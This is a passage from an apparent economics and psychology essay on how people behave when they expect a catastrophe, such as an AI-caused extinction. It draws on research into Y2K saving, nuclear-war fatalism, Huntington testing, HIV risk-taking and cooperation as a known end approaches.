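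Currency in circulation rose by 3.78% in the week to 22 December 1999, about twice the rise in the week to 18 March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, according to CoinDesk's *US Cash in Circulation Sees Biggest Increase Since the Y2K Bug Panic* (2020). But the measure includes notes in bank vaults as well as in people's wallets. Much of the 1999 rise was probably precautionary saving by banks, which filled their vaults in case customers wanted cash, rather than by households.

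The Federal Reserve also worried that banks and bond dealers would stop lending to each other around the date. It accepted more kinds of security for its loans to dealers, lent for up to 90 days, and opened a special lending programme for banks that ran from October 1999 to April 2000 (St. Louis Fed, 1999). Borrowing under that programme peaked at only $1.2 billion, on 30 December. The Federal Reserve also sold dealers options on $481 billion of overnight loans, which gave them the right to borrow at a set rate around the new year. No dealer used one. The options may still have been useful, because dealers who knew they could borrow on 31 December had less reason to hoard cash in November.

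Y2K thus moved people in the direction the theory of precautionary saving predicts. About a quarter of Americans stockpiled goods, and banks held tens of billions of dollars more in cash, while the Martinezes, who expected Camping's Rapture, planned to have nothing left. The evidence on total saving is weaker, because taking $500 out of the bank only changes the form of a person's savings, and no survey followed the same families closely enough to show whether they cut other spending to pay for their supplies.

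### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Very little went wrong on 1 January. Banker & Tradesman reported that a fault at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago delayed about $700,000 in tax payments by a day, out of some $15 billion the system handled nationwide. In the CBS News poll taken afterwards, 63% of Americans credited the repairs for the lack of trouble, and 32% thought the problem had never been serious.

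The US Commerce Department had estimated the cost of American repairs at about $100 billion. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of this spending was wasted, because countries and small businesses that did little had few serious failures either. On this view, most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. The comparison is fair, but it probably understates what the repairs achieved, because countries that started late relied less on old computers and could use software that American and British firms had already corrected.

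Engineers did have evidence before the date. They could set a test machine's clock forward to 2000 to see whether a program failed, and some did. They could not test how the failures would combine if thousands of organisations had them in the same week, or how quickly staff would fix them. Quiggin's case depends on most of those failures being minor and easy to fix, which is plausible for a school's records but harder to accept for a bank that cannot tell which customers have paid.

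## Why many people who expect a catastrophe carry on as before

Most people who tell researchers that they expect a catastrophe change their behavior very little, unlike Camping's followers, whose belief led them to turn down $500. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 surveys and experiments, most of them American, and concluded that "most people do nothing" about the danger.

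### One chance in three of dying

By the early 1980s, about 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. But they were less sure that a war would happen at all. On average, people put the chance of one in their lifetime at one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey. Fiske concludes that the typical person in effect saw about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack.

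People told researchers that nuclear war made them feel fear, worry and sadness, but they seldom thought about it unless asked. In one survey, 77% supported a freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons. Yet most people never wrote to a politician, gave money to a campaign or signed a petition. Fiske compares them to a friend with cancer who had a one in three chance of dying, believed she could not change the odds and went on with her normal life. Some people called the friend brave and others said she was in denial.

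This case is the closest so far to the fear of AI. The war had no date, people thought it possible rather than certain, and few expected to survive it.

The small minority who did act thought about nuclear war more often and believed they could do something about it. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a war but that nobody would survive one, while survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that citizens could not prevent a war but that some people could survive it. Each group's actions fit its beliefs, though people who have joined a campaign also have a motive to think that campaigns work.

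Reminding people of the danger had little effect on what they did. In November 1983, the television film *The Day After* showed Americans the aftermath of a nuclear attack but did not suggest anything they could do. Viewers became more pessimistic about their chances of survival, and some worried more for at least two weeks. Even people who had not watched it thought about nuclear war more, probably because of the news coverage. But opinions on arms control stayed the same, and the White House did not receive a large number of letters. Some viewers contacted antinuclear groups, mostly to ask for information.

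### People who decline to find out

People at risk of Huntington disease cannot prevent it, but they can find out whether they will get it and plan accordingly. In *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) used a study of 1,001 people who had an affected parent or other close relative and had not taken the genetic test when they joined. Over about ten years, only 7% took it, and only 5% of the group took it before they had any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, and consultations might double the cost.

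Doctors examined the participants regularly but did not tell them the results. As signs of the disease built up and the true chance of having the mutation approached 100%, participants' average estimate of that chance rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among those with unmistakable signs, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the mutation.

Untested people also planned as if they were healthy. People who knew they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they did not, and more likely to make a major financial change. Untested people retired at the same rate as those who knew they did not have it, even when their symptoms implied at least a 90% chance that they did. Few participants knew they were carriers, and people who choose to get tested may be more inclined to plan. But that would not explain why untested people's estimates of their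 own risk were so inaccurate.

Oster and colleagues explain this with an optimal expectations model adapted from the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker. In standard theory, free information can never make a person worse off, but in this model it can, because people also enjoy looking forward to a good future. Someone who hasn't taken the test can be more hopeful than the evidence justifies, but must then make decisions that fit that belief.

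Suppose a healthy life with the right plans is worth 1 to a woman, and a life with Huntington disease and the right plans is worth 0. Making the wrong plans costs her Φ (phi) in either case. The weight she puts on looking forward to the future is *δ* (delta), and her true chance of having the mutation is *p*. If she remains untested and believes she is healthy, she gets *δ* from looking forward to a healthy life. She then gets 1 − *p* on average from the life she actually has, minus *p*Φ because her plans may be wrong. If she takes the test, her plans will be right, but she can look forward to a healthy life only if the result is good. As long as she would otherwise act as if she were healthy, the test is worth taking only if

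*p* × (Φ − *δ*) > the cost of the test

If *p* is 50% and Φ is 0.5, the test would be worth 0.25 to someone who cared only about outcomes. If *δ* is 0.4, it is worth only 0.05, and a small fee or an inconvenient appointment could put her off. She would keep planning for good health until her true risk passed 80%. If *δ* were larger than Φ, she would refuse the test even if it were free.

In the researchers' fitted model, wrong plans cost people about 180 times as much as the test. Making the test free would raise the testing rate only from 5% to 10%. The participants' own reasons fit this result, since 60% said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason for not testing, and only 20% said the same of the financial cost.

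The model exaggerates how hopeful people are. It predicts that most untested people will say they have no chance of carrying the mutation, but a typical answer was about 40%. A model of simple wishful thinking makes very similar predictions. The data therefore support the idea that people benefit from hope, but cannot show that they weigh its drawbacks. People may just avoid noticing the signs.

False hope should do less harm to someone who fears AI than to someone at risk of Huntington disease. In the earlier example, a woman who ignored a 50% chance of the world ending in ten years lost the equivalent of less than 6% of her yearly spending. In the model, Φ is small, so even a little pleasure from looking forward to old age would be worth more to her than better plans. The calculation changes if she could help prevent the catastrophe, because her hope might then stop her from trying.

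### What people who expect the end want done

In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) found that nearly a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. They also asked people what they wanted done about global risks. They tested their questions in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then recruited Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion for the main survey.

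After answering questions about the end of the world, each participant read about one randomly chosen global risk, such as pandemics or unregulated AI. The psychologists asked how serious the risk was and whether the participant would support extreme action against it. According to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, the options were spending 10% of national income, imposing martial law and overthrowing the government.

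*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people who blamed humans and people who expected divine intervention still responded in opposite ways after the team controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiracy thinking and religious fundamentalism. People who thought the end would be good were, unsurprisingly, more willing to tolerate the risks, but the psychologists were puzzled that they also gave more support to extreme action. Billet told DW that people who believe a utopia will follow, and that they have a part in bringing it about, can bear threats that distress others.

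The study helps to explain why people who expect the world to end disagree about what governments should do. It explains much less about how they run their own lives, because people can tell a researcher that they support martial law without giving anything up.

Polls about AI show a similar gap between concern and priorities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development.

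A few months earlier, the magazine The Argument had asked 3,008 registered voters about extinction and their priorities. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can worry about AI and still put the cost of living and healthcare first. But that ranking is odd for someone who really expects everyone to die soon. The question may also have let people answer "likely" while thinking of a distant century.

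### Is there really a gap?

Some of these people are acting consistently with their beliefs. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that the median American in their online survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. That is a risk of about 0.05% a year, which gives a person almost no reason to change a pension plan. Even the one in three lifetime risk from the nuclear surveys is only about 1% a year over forty years. In the earlier two-period example, a cautious saver (with a *θ* of 3) who faced a one in three chance of catastrophe would save 47% of her money instead of 50%, a difference an observer would hardly notice.

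Hedging of this kind cannot explain the Huntington results, because a person with a 90% chance of serious illness should plan quite differently from a healthy one. It also doesn't explain why people do so little to prevent a catastrophe. A low probability is a good reason to keep saving, but it may still justify a large effort to reduce the danger.

Many people may also have no settled belief about extinction and make up an answer when a pollster asks. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in how to weigh probabilities against stakes. The training contained no news about extinction, but the trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% for the untrained group. In a separate experiment, the researchers got people to lower the probability at which they thought preventing extinction should become society's top priority,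 from a median of 20% to 9.5%. The priority people gave it relative to healthcare or education did not change, so the probabilities they state may have little to do with what they think is important.

Survey answers also depend on wording. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, another 2026 survey, only 41% were concerned that any technology would end the human race, far below Quinnipiac's 73% for AI alone. Some of the difference may come from timing, and "threaten" is a weaker word than "end". Politics may also affect the answers. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence or learned which answer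 other liberals give.

Feeling powerless is the best-supported explanation for political inaction. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction. But they rated governments' ability to help at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a typical citizen's at 3.0. Fiske argues that inaction is not irrational if people are right that their own efforts would make no difference.

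Powerlessness does not explain why people leave their private plans unchanged, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely and unstoppable has an especially good reason to spend now. One survey in Fiske's review did find a group who said that the prospect of nuclear war justified immediate pleasure, and Russett and Slemrod's more fearful Americans saved less. But most people may rarely reconsider their savings plan or career. Habit also explains some of the political inaction, because most people do little beyond voting on any issue.

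### How researchers could tell the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true of the same person, but they predict different results in studies researchers could run on people who say they fear AI.

| Possible explanation | What researchers could do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People have no settled belief | Ask the same people again months later, in different words | Their answers change a lot without any news |
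| They feel powerless | Show half of them, chosen at random, a step that has worked before | Those shown the step act more often than the rest |
| They protect their hope | Offer a free summary of expert forecasts | Worried people turn it down, even though it costs nothing |
| They follow habits | Study people who have to make a new choice, such as how much to pay into a new employer's pension | Beliefs affect the new choice but not older arrangements |
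| They are hedging | Compare the savings of people who give different odds | Savings differ little at low odds and a lot near certainty |

When people think a catastrophe is unlikely, it is hard to tell whether they are hedging or protecting their hope, because either way their saving barely changes. If they put the odds at 90%, a hedger would save much less, while someone protecting their hope might carry on as before, as the untested people in the Huntington study did. But a survey that asks only for people's own odds could miss this, because someone protecting their hope may report a low number. The Huntington researchers could compare people's beliefs with their medical signs. Nobody has an equally reliable measure of the risk from AI, so researchers would have to look for other signs of avoidance, such as whether people ignore free forecasts.

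## Taking more risks when there seems less to lose

People who expect a short future may also be more willing to risk their lives. They may believe that they have fewer years to lose, that the harm will reach them anyway, or that a risky gamble is their only hope. Researchers have studied all three reasons, though mostly among people who feared infection, bankruptcy or defeat rather than the end of the world.

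### Fewer years to lose

Oster (2012), in *HIV and sexual behavior change*, compares two men deciding whether to have risky sex where HIV is common. Without treatment, the virus kills about ten years after infection. A man who would otherwise live eleven more years loses one year if he catches it, while a man who would otherwise live fifty more loses forty. The man with eleven years left has much less reason to be careful, even if he enjoys life just as much.

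The same reasoning applies to someone who fears AI. Suppose a woman would live for another fifty years if AI did not kill everyone first. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the table shows how many years she should expect to lose by dying in a motorcycle crash today, of an infection in ten years or of smoking in thirty.

| Chance of the end within ten years | Crash today | Infection | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
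| 0% | 50 years | 40 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 39 years | 29 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 7 years | 1.4 years |

At even odds, she has little reason to quit smoking to live longer, but she still has good reason to wear a helmet, because a crash would take fourteen years from her life. As people's expected time left shrinks, they therefore lose the reason to avoid slow dangers long before they lose the reason to avoid sudden ones. This is consistent with the finding that Huntington carriers were less likely than non-carriers to have quit smoking.

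Oster asked why earlier studies had found that Africans hardly changed their sexual behavior as HIV spread. Part of the answer is that risky sex spreads HIV, so places with a lot of HIV tend to have a lot of risky sex even if people there have become more careful. To avoid this problem, Oster used surveys from 14 African countries and predicted each area's HIV rate from its distance to the middle of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, near the earliest known cases. Distance should affect when the virus arrived but not how people behaved beforehand. Oster estimated that a doubling of the HIV rate lowered the share of married people with more than one partner by about a fifth. Unmarried people showed no clear change.

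If a short horizon makes people less careful, they should respond less to HIV where other things are likely to kill them first. Oster used deaths among young children as a sign of poor adult survival, and found that married people did respond less in areas where more young children died. The contrast was sharper for malaria. In areas with a climate unsuited to the disease, a doubling of the HIV rate cut the share of married people with several partners by more than half, but the share rose where the malaria season lasted over seven months.

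That rise is a problem for the theory, which predicts that people with short lives will respond less to HIV, not that they will take more risks. By Oster's figures, malaria also caused only about 3% of non-HIV deaths among people aged 15 to 60, so it can hardly have shortened adults' expected lifespans enough to explain such a large contrast. Oster found that malarial areas were no poorer or less educated after accounting for other differences, but they may have differed in ways the surveys missed.

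Death in childbirth should be a better test, since it accounted for about 30% of such deaths among women of childbearing age. Oster compared younger women, who had most of their pregnancies ahead of them, with older women, and subtracted the same age difference among men. The result was in the expected direction, but about five-sixths of it came from the men, because younger men responded more strongly to HIV in places where many women died in childbirth. The result therefore depends on assuming that young women there would have become as careful as the young men if childbirth had been safer.

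*new study on the links between aids and behavior in africa* (2007), a blog post about an earlier version of the work, raises a different objection. Teachers and government officials had more to lose than most Africans, yet AIDS hit them especially hard. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because most people who died in the early 2000s had caught the virus about ten years earlier, when they may have known less about it.

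### When one more exposure hardly matters

Fatalism can also make people careless, and it does not require any other cause of death. Suppose a man will face *n* further exposures to a danger whatever he does, each with a probability *q* of killing him, and he is considering one more. The extra exposure changes his fate only if it would kill him and all the others would spare him. It therefore costs him

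*q* × (1 − *q*)^*n*

of the value he puts on surviving. With fifty unavoidable exposures, the cost first rises with the danger and then collapses:

| Risk of each exposure | Chance that the other fifty spare him | Cost of one more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 61% | 0.61% |
| 2% | 36% | 0.73% |
| 5% | 8% | 0.38% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

An act with a 10% risk reduces his chance of survival by about a twelfth as much as an act with a 1% risk, because at 10% he is almost certainly doomed already. The reduction is largest when the risk *q* is 1/(*n* + 1), which is about 2% here.

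The argument is sound only if he cannot avoid the other fifty exposures. If each carries a 10% risk and he considers them one at a time, each seems to make almost no difference to his chance of survival, so he could end up accepting all 51. Avoiding them all would raise that chance from under 1% to certainty.

In *Scared Straight or Scared to Death*, Kerwin (2022) looked for this kind of fatalism in southern Malawi, where people greatly overestimate how easily HIV spreads. A year of regular unprotected sex with an infected partner carries an average risk of infection of about 10%, or roughly one in a thousand per act. Nearly half of participants thought a single act was certain to infect them.

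Kerwin chose 70 villages at random and had interviewers explain the 10% figure to people in half of them. The interviewers surveyed 1,503 adults in 2012 and found 1,292 of them again one to four months later. The explanation lowered people's estimates of the risk, both per act and per year, by almost 40 percentage points. People who weigh danger against pleasure should then have more sex, and those who heard the explanation had about 11% more on average. *Learning from Others’ HIV Testing* describes a similar response in another experiment in rural Malawi, where people used condoms less after they lowered their estimates of how many deaths AIDS caused.

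The tenth of people who had started with the highest estimates did the opposite, and those who heard the true figure had 49% less sex than those who did not. They were also about 25 percentage points more likely to say they had taken an HIV test since the first interview, although nobody had encouraged them to. Both changes make sense if these people had thought they were bound to catch the virus.

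But that tenth contained only 112 people. Part of the gap came from the uninformed, who went from 1.9 to 2.6 sex acts a week, while the informed went from 1.7 to 0.9. Kerwin suggests that fatalism caused the rise as well, but in such a small group some of it could be chance. The reversal appeared only among people who thought a single act with a random partner carried a risk above 80%, whereas under the formula the turning point is 20% for someone with four unavoidable exposures. Kerwin thinks people may use a cruder rule, in which they are safe up to a certain number of exposures and doomed beyond it.

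The result is more believable because the drop was larger among people who had been having more sex, as the theory predicts. The trial's registry entry, Kerwin (2020), dates from eight years after the fieldwork, but Kerwin had already reported the same pattern in other Malawian data, using the same measures of belief and behavior.

The finding applies only loosely to AI, because most people who fear AI are not exposing themselves to the danger through their own repeated choices. It is more relevant to people who warn the public. If some listeners already think disaster is nearly certain, a more alarming estimate could make them less careful, and evidence that the danger is avoidable might do more good.

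### Long shots

Gambling for resurrection is economists' term for taking a bad bet when you expect to lose and only a big win can save you. Suppose a company has $80 million and owes $100 million. If it closes, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead stake the $80 million on a project that has a one in ten chance of returning $300 million and otherwise returns nothing. The project loses $50 million on average. But the owners keep $200 million after repaying the debt if it succeeds and are no worse off if it fails, so the bet is worth $20 million to them on average. The lenders can then expect to recover only $10 million, instead of the $80 million they would get if the company closed.

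The standard example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. High interest rates had ruined many of these mortgage lenders, but regulators let them stay open, and government insurance gave depositors no reason to withdraw their money. Some lenders put the money into speculative property and risky bonds. The crisis eventually cost taxpayers about $124 billion. But gambling was not the only cause. George Akerlof and Paul Romer argued in *Looting* (1993) that some owners, with no hope of recovery, paid themselves as much as they could before the collapse.

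Ordinary companies seem to gamble less than the theory predicts. Gregor Andrade and Steven Kaplan (1998) studied 31 companies that got into trouble after borrowing heavily for buyouts, and found no sign that they had turned to riskier investments. Erik Gilje (2016) found that oil and gas companies shifted away from risky exploratory drilling as they neared financial distress. Assaf Eisdorfer (2008), however, did find evidence of gambling in a broader sample of distressed firms. One likely reason companies hold back is that lenders watch a struggling borrower closely and can call in their loans. Managers also have their jobs and reputations to lose, even when shareholders have nothing left to lose.

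Political leaders may have less to restrain them from taking risks. In *War and Punishment* (2000), the political scientist Hein Goemans argued that some leaders keep fighting a losing war because they expect prison, exile or death even after a moderate defeat, so a heavier defeat would leave them little worse off. His main case is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders began unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 although they knew it would probably bring in the United States. But the German navy had promised that Britain would give in within months. Leaders who believed that promise misjudged the odds rather than knowingly gambling on an unlikely victory.

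People sometimes gamble to avoid a loss even when they alone would bear it. In a hypothetical choice posed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979), 92% of people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would lose more on average. But in later experiments, the economist Alex Imas found that people took bigger risks after losses on paper and smaller ones once they had handed over the money.

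Someone who expects AI to kill everyone is in some ways like the owners of the failing company, because neither can lose more than everything. If a government believes that its present course carries a 90% risk of extinction, a drastic plan with an 80% risk looks like an improvement. But if the true risk of the present course is 10%, the plan makes extinction eight times as likely. A company that expects to lose a race to build AI could make the same mistake. The case for a long shot depends almost entirely on how bad the alternative is, which is what AI forecasters disagree about most.

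### After floods, earthquakes and wars

These explanations all assume that people's tastes stay the same while their circumstances change. Disasters might also change those tastes, making survivors bolder, more cautious or less patient. Researchers usually test this by offering people gambles with known odds, or a choice between money now and more money later.

Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, offered about 1,550 people in 120 Indonesian villages a choice of six gambles. The safest paid about a day's wage for certain, and riskier ones could pay up to four days' wages. Only 17% chose one of the two riskiest. In villages that had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years, the share was 7 percentage points (41%) lower.

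Their beliefs may explain why. People who had been through a flood put the chance of a flood in the next year at 43% on average, compared with 12% for others and a true figure of about 3%. A person who expects to need money after a flood has good reason to avoid gambling with it now. The same caution leads people to save before a catastrophe they expect to survive. Oster's theory predicts the opposite for people who expect to die.

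However, only about a dozen of the villages had been hit, and Cameron and Shah measured attitudes after the disasters but not before. They found no sign that bolder people had moved away, and they took account of each village's earlier disasters, but they could not rule out that people in the affected villages had always been more cautious.

*Do Risk Preferences Change* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) uses a national survey of 3,221 people in Japan, taken one or two months before the great earthquake of March 2011 and again ten or eleven months after it. Both times, people were asked how much they would pay for a hypothetical lottery ticket with an even chance of winning about $1,000. Men who had felt the strongest shaking became more willing to take risks, and were also more likely to gamble at least once a week. The change in their attitudes was still there five years later. Women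 showed no consistent change.

The effect was modest. Above a moderate level of shaking, a tenfold increase in its force lowered men's aversion to risk by about 5%, half of the usual gap between men and women. The survey also included very few of the coastal towns where the tsunami killed most of its victims. But the study shows that measuring attitudes only after a disaster can mislead. When Hanaoka and colleagues used only the survey taken after the earthquake, the effect on men disappeared, because even before the earthquake, cautious people had tended to live where the government expected fewer large earthquakes.

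That weakness affects most other studies in the field, whose results also conflict. In Afghanistan, Michael Callen and colleagues (2014) asked some people to recall a frightening experience before they chose between gambles. Those who had lived near violent attacks then more strongly preferred options with a certain payoff. Catherine Eckel and colleagues (2009), by contrast, found that people who had fled Hurricane Katrina took more risks soon afterwards. Results on patience conflict too. Callen (2015) found that Sri Lankan workers who had experienced the 2004 tsunami were more willing to wait for money, while Maarten Voors and colleagues (2012) found that exposure to civil war in Burundi made people less patient and more willing to take risks. Yating Chuang and Laura Schechter reviewed such studies in 2015 and found no consistent direction in the effects.

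Hanaoka and colleagues mention Imas's distinction between losses on paper and losses already suffered as a possible explanation. It could explain why families become cautious after a flood has destroyed their property, but not why Japanese men and women reacted differently to the same earthquake. Stress might explain that difference, since men in the places shaken hardest reported more stress, depression and sleeplessness, while women there showed no clear change.

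Even a consistent result would be weak evidence about people who expect a catastrophe. Survivors have lost property, received aid, grieved and learned that they can live through a disaster, and most of them still expect a long life. The Indonesian flood victims come closest because they had beliefs about future floods, but they expected to survive the next one. A small gamble for cash is also a poor measure of what someone would do if they thought they had ten years left. For example, a woman who decides that quitting smoking is no longer worth the trouble may be as cautious with money as before.

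### Reminders of death in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to study the effect of mortality more directly by asking people to think about their own deaths. Much of this work comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of death by clinging to the values of their culture. In an experiment by Jeff Greenberg and colleagues (1994), American students wrote about either their own death or watching television. Those who wrote about death then more strongly preferred an author who praised the United States to one who criticised it.

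Many Labs 4, a replication project led by Richard Klein, repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no effect. Some of the laboratories used materials designed with the original researchers' advice, but this made no difference. Armand Chatard and colleagues objected that several laboratories had tested fewer people than planned. They reported an effect when they excluded those laboratories and any that had not followed the advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues analysed the data under many rules for whom to include, and still found little support for the effect.

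The replication concerned patriotism, so it does not directly test whether thoughts of death make people reckless. An experiment by Vladas Griskevicius and colleagues (2011) tests this more directly. American students read a news story about rising violence and then chose between gambles and between sooner and later payments. Those who had grown up poor became more impatient and more willing to gamble, while those who had grown up rich did the opposite. Gillian Pepper and colleagues (2017) tried three times to find the same pattern in Britain and failed, although they had adapted the story for British readers. Even if the pattern appeared every time, it would be weak evidence about how people behave when they expect to have little time left, because a student who has just read about violence still expects to graduate.

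The loss of future years is the best-supported reason for taking more risks, because the Huntington comparison and Oster's surveys both support it, but the evidence is much better for slow dangers such as smoking than for sudden ones. The evidence for fatalism comes mainly from 112 people in Kerwin's study, and long shots seem to tempt people most when someone else would bear the losses. If people who expect an AI catastrophe behave like the Huntington carriers, we would expect them to start skipping cancer screenings first, and to stop wearing seat belts only much later, if at all.

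## How people treat others when the future seems short

The amount of future people expect may affect how they treat each other, as well as whether they take risks that mostly endanger themselves, such as skipping a cancer screening. One reason to keep a promise is that the other person will remember if you break it, and this matters less if you may never deal with each other again. Yet people who think they have little time left often want to spend it with those they love, which might make them kinder. Economists have mostly studied the temptation to cheat, while psychologists have mostly studied the desire to be with family and friends.

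### Why honesty pays between people who will meet again

Economists describe the temptation to cheat with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two traders each choose to deal honestly or cheat. Two honest traders get 3 each and two cheats get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest trader gets nothing. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so two selfish traders who meet only once will both cheat, although both would be better off if both were honest.

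Regular meetings can change this. Suppose each trader deals honestly until the other cheats, and then cheats at every later meeting. Let *δ* (delta) now be the weight a trader gives to the next meeting compared with this one. Staying honest brings 3 every time, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. Cheating brings 5 now and 1 at each later meeting, which is worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty is worth at least as much if

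*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

As Dal Bó notes in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), this weight includes people's beliefs about whether they will meet again at all. A fear of catastrophe therefore lowers it, just as impatience does:

| How often the traders meet | *δ* with impatience of 3% a year | *δ* with even odds of doom within ten years | *δ* with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
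| Every five years | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Every ten years | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Traders who meet every year keep nearly all their reason to be honest, even with a 50% chance of doom within ten years. Only traders who meet once a decade give their next meeting a weight as low as the threshold of 0.5, and ordinary impatience takes it lower. The chance of doom also makes favours less worthwhile when they are repaid late. If a woman trains an apprentice who will repay her twice over in ten years, a 50% chance of doom means she can expect only to break even.

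A large enough gain from cheating can also end cooperation between people who meet often. If a single betrayal brought 40 instead of 5, *δ* would have to be at least 0.95 for cooperation to last. Traders who meet every year could sustain cooperation if they were only impatient, but not if they also saw a 50% chance of catastrophe. Rival AI companies may have a similarly large incentive to cheat.

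A known end date threatens cooperation more than an uncertain one. Suppose two traders know that the world will end on 21 May. At their last meeting, neither has future trade to protect, so both cheat. Because they can foresee this, they have no reason to be honest at the meeting before either, and the same reasoning applies back to their first meeting. In practice people seldom cheat from the start, but cooperation does tend to fall as a known last round approaches, which economists call an end effect.

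A predicted doomsday should remove the selfish reason to deal fairly only for people who are almost sure of it. Suppose two traders meet every year, discount the future at 3% and expect no further danger if the date passes safely. A trader who cheats at the last meeting before the date gains 2 at once, but if the world survives she loses 2 at every later meeting. Those losses add up to so much that a 3% chance of survival is enough to keep her honest. Most of Harold Camping's followers put the chance of survival at 1.4% or less, so in theory they had no selfish reason to deal fairly, unless they feared God's judgment as the Millerites did. Even a trader who doubts a prophecy has to worry that a partner who believes it will cheat.

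### Last rounds in the laboratory

Dal Bó tested the theory on 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played prisoner's dilemmas against strangers for money. In half the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. Students cooperated (the equivalent of dealing honestly) 9% of the time when they knew there would be only one round, 27% when there was a 50% chance of another round, and 37% when the chance was 75%.

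To test whether longer games encourage cooperation simply because they are longer, Dal Bó told students in the other sessions exactly how many rounds they would play. He matched the length of these games to the average length of the dice games. In the fourth round, 35% of students cooperated if a die roll could still lead to a fifth, but only 11% did if they knew the fourth was the last. Students who knew the length of the game also cooperated less in the first round, at 35% compared with 46% in the dice games.

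Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. By the formula above, cooperation needs a *δ* of at least 0.54 with one and 0.45 with the other. When the chance of another round was 50%, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds where the threshold was 0.54 and in 19% where it was 0.45. The theory came impressively close, given that the students had not done the algebra.

But expecting a long future is not enough to make people cooperate. Even with a 75% chance of another round, well above both thresholds, players chose to cheat most of the time. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each student play between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation fell to low levels where the theory ruled it out, but experienced players often failed to achieve it even where the theory allowed it. In an earlier version of the paper, the economists doubted the common assumption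 that people cooperate whenever they can.

The effect of a known ending also takes time to spread to earlier rounds. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one in which students played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each. Players gradually learned to cooperate up to a certain round and cheat from then on. With experience they switched earlier, because the best reply to someone who will cheat from round five is to cheat from round four. In the eight-round games, cooperation at first lasted about six rounds, and later only four or five. But in the version with the more favourable payoffs, cooperation in the first round rose to almost 90% and had not begun to fall by the thirtieth game.

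One reason is that cooperating at the start of a long game takes little trust. Embrey and colleagues calculate how likely a player must think it is that the other will return cooperation, instead of always cheating, before cooperating is worthwhile. With the traders' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum is 8% when eight rounds remain, 20% when four remain, 33% when three remain and 100% when two remain. So even people who agreed on the exact date of the end would probably treat each other well until shortly before it.

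These games involved small sums, and the students had no feelings for their anonymous partners. This design makes the calculation easier to see, but it leaves out much of what keeps people honest, such as guilt, affection and the habit of behaving decently.

### A world that players knew would be deleted

Online games restore some of this because players build up possessions and friendships over weeks. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 275 million records of what 81,174 players did in a test version of ArcheAge, a Korean fantasy game in which people farm, build houses, trade and fight. The test ran for about eleven weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then the company deleted all characters and their possessions.

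Order did not break down. The game permits some fighting but penalises players who kill characters of their own race, which it counts as murder. Murders were common in the first weeks, when players were trying things out, then became rarer compared with permitted fights, and increased again in the last third of the test. Only 334 players, or 0.4% of everyone who had ever joined, committed a murder in the last two weeks, though the share must have been higher among those still playing. Some of them had become much more violent as the end approached.

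Most players who stayed until the end became more sociable, if anything. On the last day they were especially likely to form new groups and to exchange more messages and gifts than usual, and the mood of the public chat did not worsen. But they largely stopped completing quests and raising their characters' levels. The paper's title refers to their failure to follow the example of Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he would plant an apple tree even if the world were going to end tomorrow.

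Kang and colleagues also expected players to spend the game's currency before it became worthless. But players did not spend a larger share of their wealth in the final week, perhaps because a house or a boat is little use without time to enjoy it. If so, people who want to spend their savings before a catastrophe would have to start early.

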